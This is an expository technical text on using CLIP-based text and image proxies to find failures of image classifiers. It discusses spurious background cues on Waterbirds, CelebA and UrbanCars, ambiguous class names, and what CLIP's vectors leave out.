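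### Ambiguous names and writing in pictures

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched for images that match a class name for the wrong reason. They split CLIP's internal representation of an image into components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 30,000 entries, with at most 64 active for any image.

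If $a_j$ is the activation of component $j$ and $y$ the cosine similarity between the image and the class name, the component contributes roughly

$$R_j \approx a_j \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

For each class, they computed the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of this contribution on true images of the class. They then took images of other classes that still scored high for the class name, and flagged a component if

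$$\frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} > 3$$

The component pushed a wrong image towards the class far more than it pushed right ones. A person then inspected what the component responded to. The search found 232 cases of four kinds.

Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether better prompts help separate true images of a class from the misleading ones. The table gives the change in AUC compared with using a short class name as the prompt.

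| Cause | Cases | Fuller class name | Fuller name and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | 76 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Text inside images | 21 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

The counts cover only what this search found in one version of CLIP, so they don't measure how common each problem is. Larger versions did better on the same cases, which is partly to be expected because the cases came from a smaller version's mistakes.

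"Crane" can mean a bird or a construction machine. A bird classifier only deals with the first meaning, but CLIP's vector for "a photo of a crane" probably reflects both. Adding "city" to the sentence may move the vector towards the machine. The text proxy would then stop predicting the bird, and the engineer would get a false alarm about cranes in cities. A fuller name such as "crane, a wading bird" should reduce the problem, and the table suggests that this helps more than adding templates.

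Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" in the paper, cause trouble, presumably because an image can match one part of the name.

Text that appears in images affects the image check more than it affects the sentences. When an engineer uses CLIP to find the landbird images closest to "a photo of water", the results may include an image with the word "water" printed on it. Text in images can also disturb the adapter, because a caption or watermark changes CLIP's vector for the image. If the target classifier doesn't react to text, the adapter has to learn to ignore that change.

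Better prompts did not help with the spurious visual cues, which suggests that the problem comes from what CLIP learned about the class rather than from the wording. However, linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors were even less robust to these cues than text prompts were.

### CLIP's own scores on Waterbirds

CLIP can also rely on backgrounds. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP on the Waterbirds dataset without training it on that data (*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, 2022). It classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly against water backgrounds but only 70.1% against land. Yang and colleagues tested two other versions of CLIP. The table shows accuracy in percent.

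| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (Ranasinghe and colleagues) | 88.3 | 70.1 | 99.1 | 90.5 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 (Yang and colleagues) | 91.6 | 59.0 | 93.4 | 44.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 (Yang and colleagues) | 55.6 | 34.0 | 99.3 | 90.2 |

All three versions do worse when the background conflicts with the bird. The ResNet-50 version does worst on landbirds on water, while the other two do worst on waterbirds on land.

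The differences come partly from the method. Ranasinghe and colleagues described the classes with lists of species names, compared them with vectors for separate parts of the image, and included "background" as a third option. They report that results change substantially with the choice of prompts. A score for "CLIP on Waterbirds" therefore depends on the model, prompts and scoring rule, and an engineer would have to measure the bias of the particular combination in use.

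On CelebA, Yang and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy does not drop for blond men, but they give no figures. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* reports worst-group accuracies of 72.2% and 75.8% for two versions of OpenAI's CLIP. Both are about twice what LaVMD's CelebA classifiers reached, so any gender bias CLIP has on this task is much milder than theirs.

### Whether a newer or larger CLIP helps

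*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (July 2026) compared 194 public models, including the newer SigLIP 2. It used CelebA and UrbanCars, a dataset that shows city and country cars on city or country backgrounds, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. A model has to ignore two misleading cues, the background and the object. The table gives the rank correlation of each factor with accuracy.

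| Factor | ImageNet, overall | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

In 26 comparisons where only model size changed, the larger model was better on ImageNet 25 times. On UrbanCars it was better 12 times and worse 13 times. The average change on UrbanCars was −4.2 points, but the split is too even to conclude that size does harm. Some individual changes were large, such as a drop in worst-group accuracy from 82.4% for one small SigLIP 2 model to 34.4% for the next size up.

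The study attributes a 25-point difference between two training datasets of similar size to careful filtering alone, but its own table makes this doubtful. DFN-2B, another carefully filtered dataset of that size, averaged 62.8% on UrbanCars, only slightly more than the 62.2% for the loosely filtered LAION-2B. The models trained on these datasets also differ in design.

ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to which CLIP model to use for a text proxy. Models within about two points of each other on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars ranging from 31.2% to 86.4%.

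### How a biased proxy distorts the diagnosis

The adapter can in principle correct CLIP's bias, but it has few training images of the cases where the correction matters. The Waterbirds training set, for example, has 56 images of waterbirds on land. No training step corrects this bias for sentences.

A simple model shows the possible effects. Suppose the error gap measured on text is the target's true gap plus a contribution from CLIP. (Real errors don't add up this neatly.) With invented numbers:

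| Attribute | True gap of the target | CLIP's contribution | Gap measured on text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.00 | +0.25 | 0.25 | false alarm |
| water | 0.30 | +0.25 | 0.55 | real failure, exaggerated |
| water | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.05 | missed failure |
| boat | 0.05 | +0.40 | 0.45 | wrong name, if "water" scores 0.30 |

When CLIP and the target classifier share a bias, the test gives the right answer even if the proxy has copied nothing from the target. Waterbirds is therefore a weak benchmark for checking whether a proxy works. CelebA is a stronger one because CLIP's bias there is mild.

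The accuracies on single subgroups give some reassurance about Waterbirds as well. LaVMD used a CLIP with vectors of 1,024 numbers, which fits the ResNet-50 version. If that was the one, CLIP and the target have opposite worst subgroups:

| Subgroup | Target | Text proxy, range over four treatments | CLIP alone, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| landbirds on water | 71.0% | 75.0% to 89.6% | 44.9% |
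| waterbirds on land | 36.1% | 35.9% to 48.9% | 59.0% |

The text proxy and the target both do worst on waterbirds on land, but CLIP does not. This is what one would expect if the adapter had learned from the target. The comparison is not conclusive, because different prompts might reverse the order of CLIP's two scores.

An engineer could get similar evidence for a new classifier by fitting adapters to several versions of CLIP. A failure that appears with all of them is less likely to come from one version's bias, though models trained on similar web data may share some biases.

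### The words inside "landbird" and "waterbird"

The two Waterbirds class names, "waterbird" and "landbird", contain the names of the two backgrounds, water and land. Evidence on word order and compound nouns suggests that this overlap creates a problem, but this is an inference, not a published finding.

LaVMD's probe text for a landbird on water is "a photo of water and landbird", and the matching text for a waterbird on land would be "a photo of land and waterbird". CLIP splits uncommon words into pieces. If it splits "landbird" into "land" and "bird", and "waterbird" into "water" and "bird", the two texts contain the same pieces in a different order.

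Earlier benchmarks, which Tong and colleagues cite, found that CLIP's vectors mostly reflect which words a sentence contains, not their order. In the extreme case, two sentences with the same words in a different order would have the same vector and get the same label. If their correct labels differ, that label would be wrong for one of them. The engineer would then see a failure involving water or land even if the image classifier ignored the background.

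The names can also hide a failure. Take again the two-feature bird classifier with weights of 1 for shape and 2 for background, which calls a waterbird in a forest a landbird (a score of $1 - 2 = -1$). Now suppose the "water" in "waterbird" adds 0.6 to the background feature of the sentence. The sentence about a waterbird in a forest then scores

$$1 + 2 \times (-1 + 0.6) = 0.2$$

and gets the right label. The test would miss a failure that every such image shows.

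The fair-model control is fairly good evidence against the first worry, that the class names alone are enough to produce an error. If they were, water and land should have come up for the fair classifier too, and they didn't.

It does not answer the second worry. A fair classifier gives the background a weight of zero, so the extra 0.6 has no effect. The names can distort the result only if the classifier already relies on the background, in which case they change how large the failure looks.

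Other results reduce this concern. DrML found the same background bias using sentences that name species instead of classes. LaVMD's words for waterbirds include "forest", which is in neither class name. On CelebA, the hair colour names contain no word for a gender.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* guards against a similar problem by naming car types such as "sedan" and "pickup" in its UrbanCars prompts, so that the words "urban" and "country" don't appear in them.

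It would be easy to take the same precaution with LaVMD by replacing "landbird" and "waterbird" with species names, repeating the test, and checking whether "water" keeps its place in the ranking. Some species names would need care. The list that Ranasinghe and colleagues used includes "Seaside Sparrow" as a landbird, though its name suggests water, and "Cardinal", which is also a rank in the Catholic Church.

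### Failures without a good description

Some failures are hard to put into words. A network can easily distinguish many textures that have no common name. A classifier of fabrics or tissue samples might fail on one grain, and the closest word, such as "rough", would also describe many others.

Orientation is easier to describe, but a description helps only if CLIP's vector reflects it, and spatial relations are on MultiMon's list. For digits, "a photo of the number 7" does not specify whether the 7 is printed, handwritten or crossed, and any of these could determine whether a classifier reads it correctly. Compression artefacts and sensor noise have technical names, but ordinary captions rarely mention them, so CLIP had few examples linking the names to the patterns.

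Dreyer and colleagues compared each strongly active component of CLIP's image vectors with the class names of ImageNet-21k, a collection of thousands of categories. A substantial fraction of the components matched no class name well. These components responded to things like clip art, scenes from computer games, watermarks, captions and car logos. All of these have names, but a language model describing birds or celebrities is unlikely to mention them.

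For most of the 17,455 components analysed, the images that activated them most strongly didn't look much alike, so even a person looking at them might not find a word for what they shared. These components also tended to activate weakly, with a correlation of 0.75 between activation and visual coherence, and many probably have little effect on predictions.

Their skin cancer experiment shows what happens when a word exists but is too broad. They trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma using vectors from a CLIP model for skin images, and found that a reddish tint counted as evidence against melanoma. Doubling the images' red channel lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%.

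An engineer using sentences would try the word "red", but "a photo of red and melanoma" could describe a red lesion or an ordinary lesion in a reddish photograph. Red in the lesion can be a sign of melanoma, as the paper notes, whereas a tint over the whole picture is an artefact. A classifier might handle red lesions correctly and fail on tinted photographs, and a single word would average the two. The test on images has a milder version of this problem, because doubling the red channel changes both the lesion and its surroundings.

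Once they had found the component, they could weaken its influence without having a precise word for it. They shifted the training vectors by random amounts along the direction that separated strongly red images from less red ones, then retrained the classifier. Adding red now lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

### Details that CLIP's vectors leave out

The skin-cancer classifier took CLIP's vectors as input, so anything it relied on had to be in them. A classifier with its own feature extractor may react to details that CLIP's vectors leave out, and then no wording or adapter will reveal the failure.

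Let $z = E_I(x)$ be CLIP's vector for an image. If an adapter $A$ trains on the squared distance to the target's features, its average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - A(z) \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z] \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z] - A(z) \rVert^2$$

The first part measures how much the target's features vary among images with the same CLIP vector. It doesn't depend on the adapter $A$, so a larger adapter or more training images can't reduce it. A better adapter can shrink the second part to zero.

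Suppose a classifier detects a disease when its score is positive. For patients with the disease, the score is 2 on ordinary X-rays and −1 on the tenth of them that have a small scanner mark in the corner. If CLIP's vector doesn't register the mark, the adapter's best output for all of these images is

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 1.7$$

The proxy then detects the disease every time, so it doesn't show the failure. Training on the plain distance instead of its square makes the best output 2, which also hides the failure completely. Writing "scanner mark" into a sentence doesn't help, because the adapter had no way to learn that the mark matters.

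CLIP seems to encode position poorly. Ranasinghe and colleagues compared the vector of each part of an image with a list of labels. In one example, every part of the picture got the label "bird", including the parts that didn't show the bird. On PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with outlined objects, the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones by only 16.4% of their combined area.

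Their own model reached 50.8% with two main changes to the training. They started from an image network trained without labels and summarised each image by taking the largest value of each coordinate over all positions. The model's accuracy on ImageNet was 45.3%, compared with 46.0% for a standard CLIP trained on the same data, so a model can lose or keep such information with almost no effect on its ImageNet accuracy. Their model was also less sensitive to backgrounds. Its accuracy on waterbirds differed by only 2.0 points between water and land backgrounds, compared with 32.1 points for the standard CLIP.

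This evidence applies only indirectly to LaVMD, because its adapter receives one vector for the whole image rather than one for each part. The image encoder's resolution may also matter. In seven matched comparisons, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* found that cutting images into coarser patches lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average, but raised it slightly on CelebA.

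An engineer can look for details the image proxy misses, without writing any sentences, by collecting new images on which the target and the proxy disagree. Some of the disagreement will come from an imperfect adapter. But if most of the images share a feature, such as a mark in the same corner, the target may be reacting to something the proxy can't represent. The engineer can test this by editing the mark out of the images and running the target classifier again.
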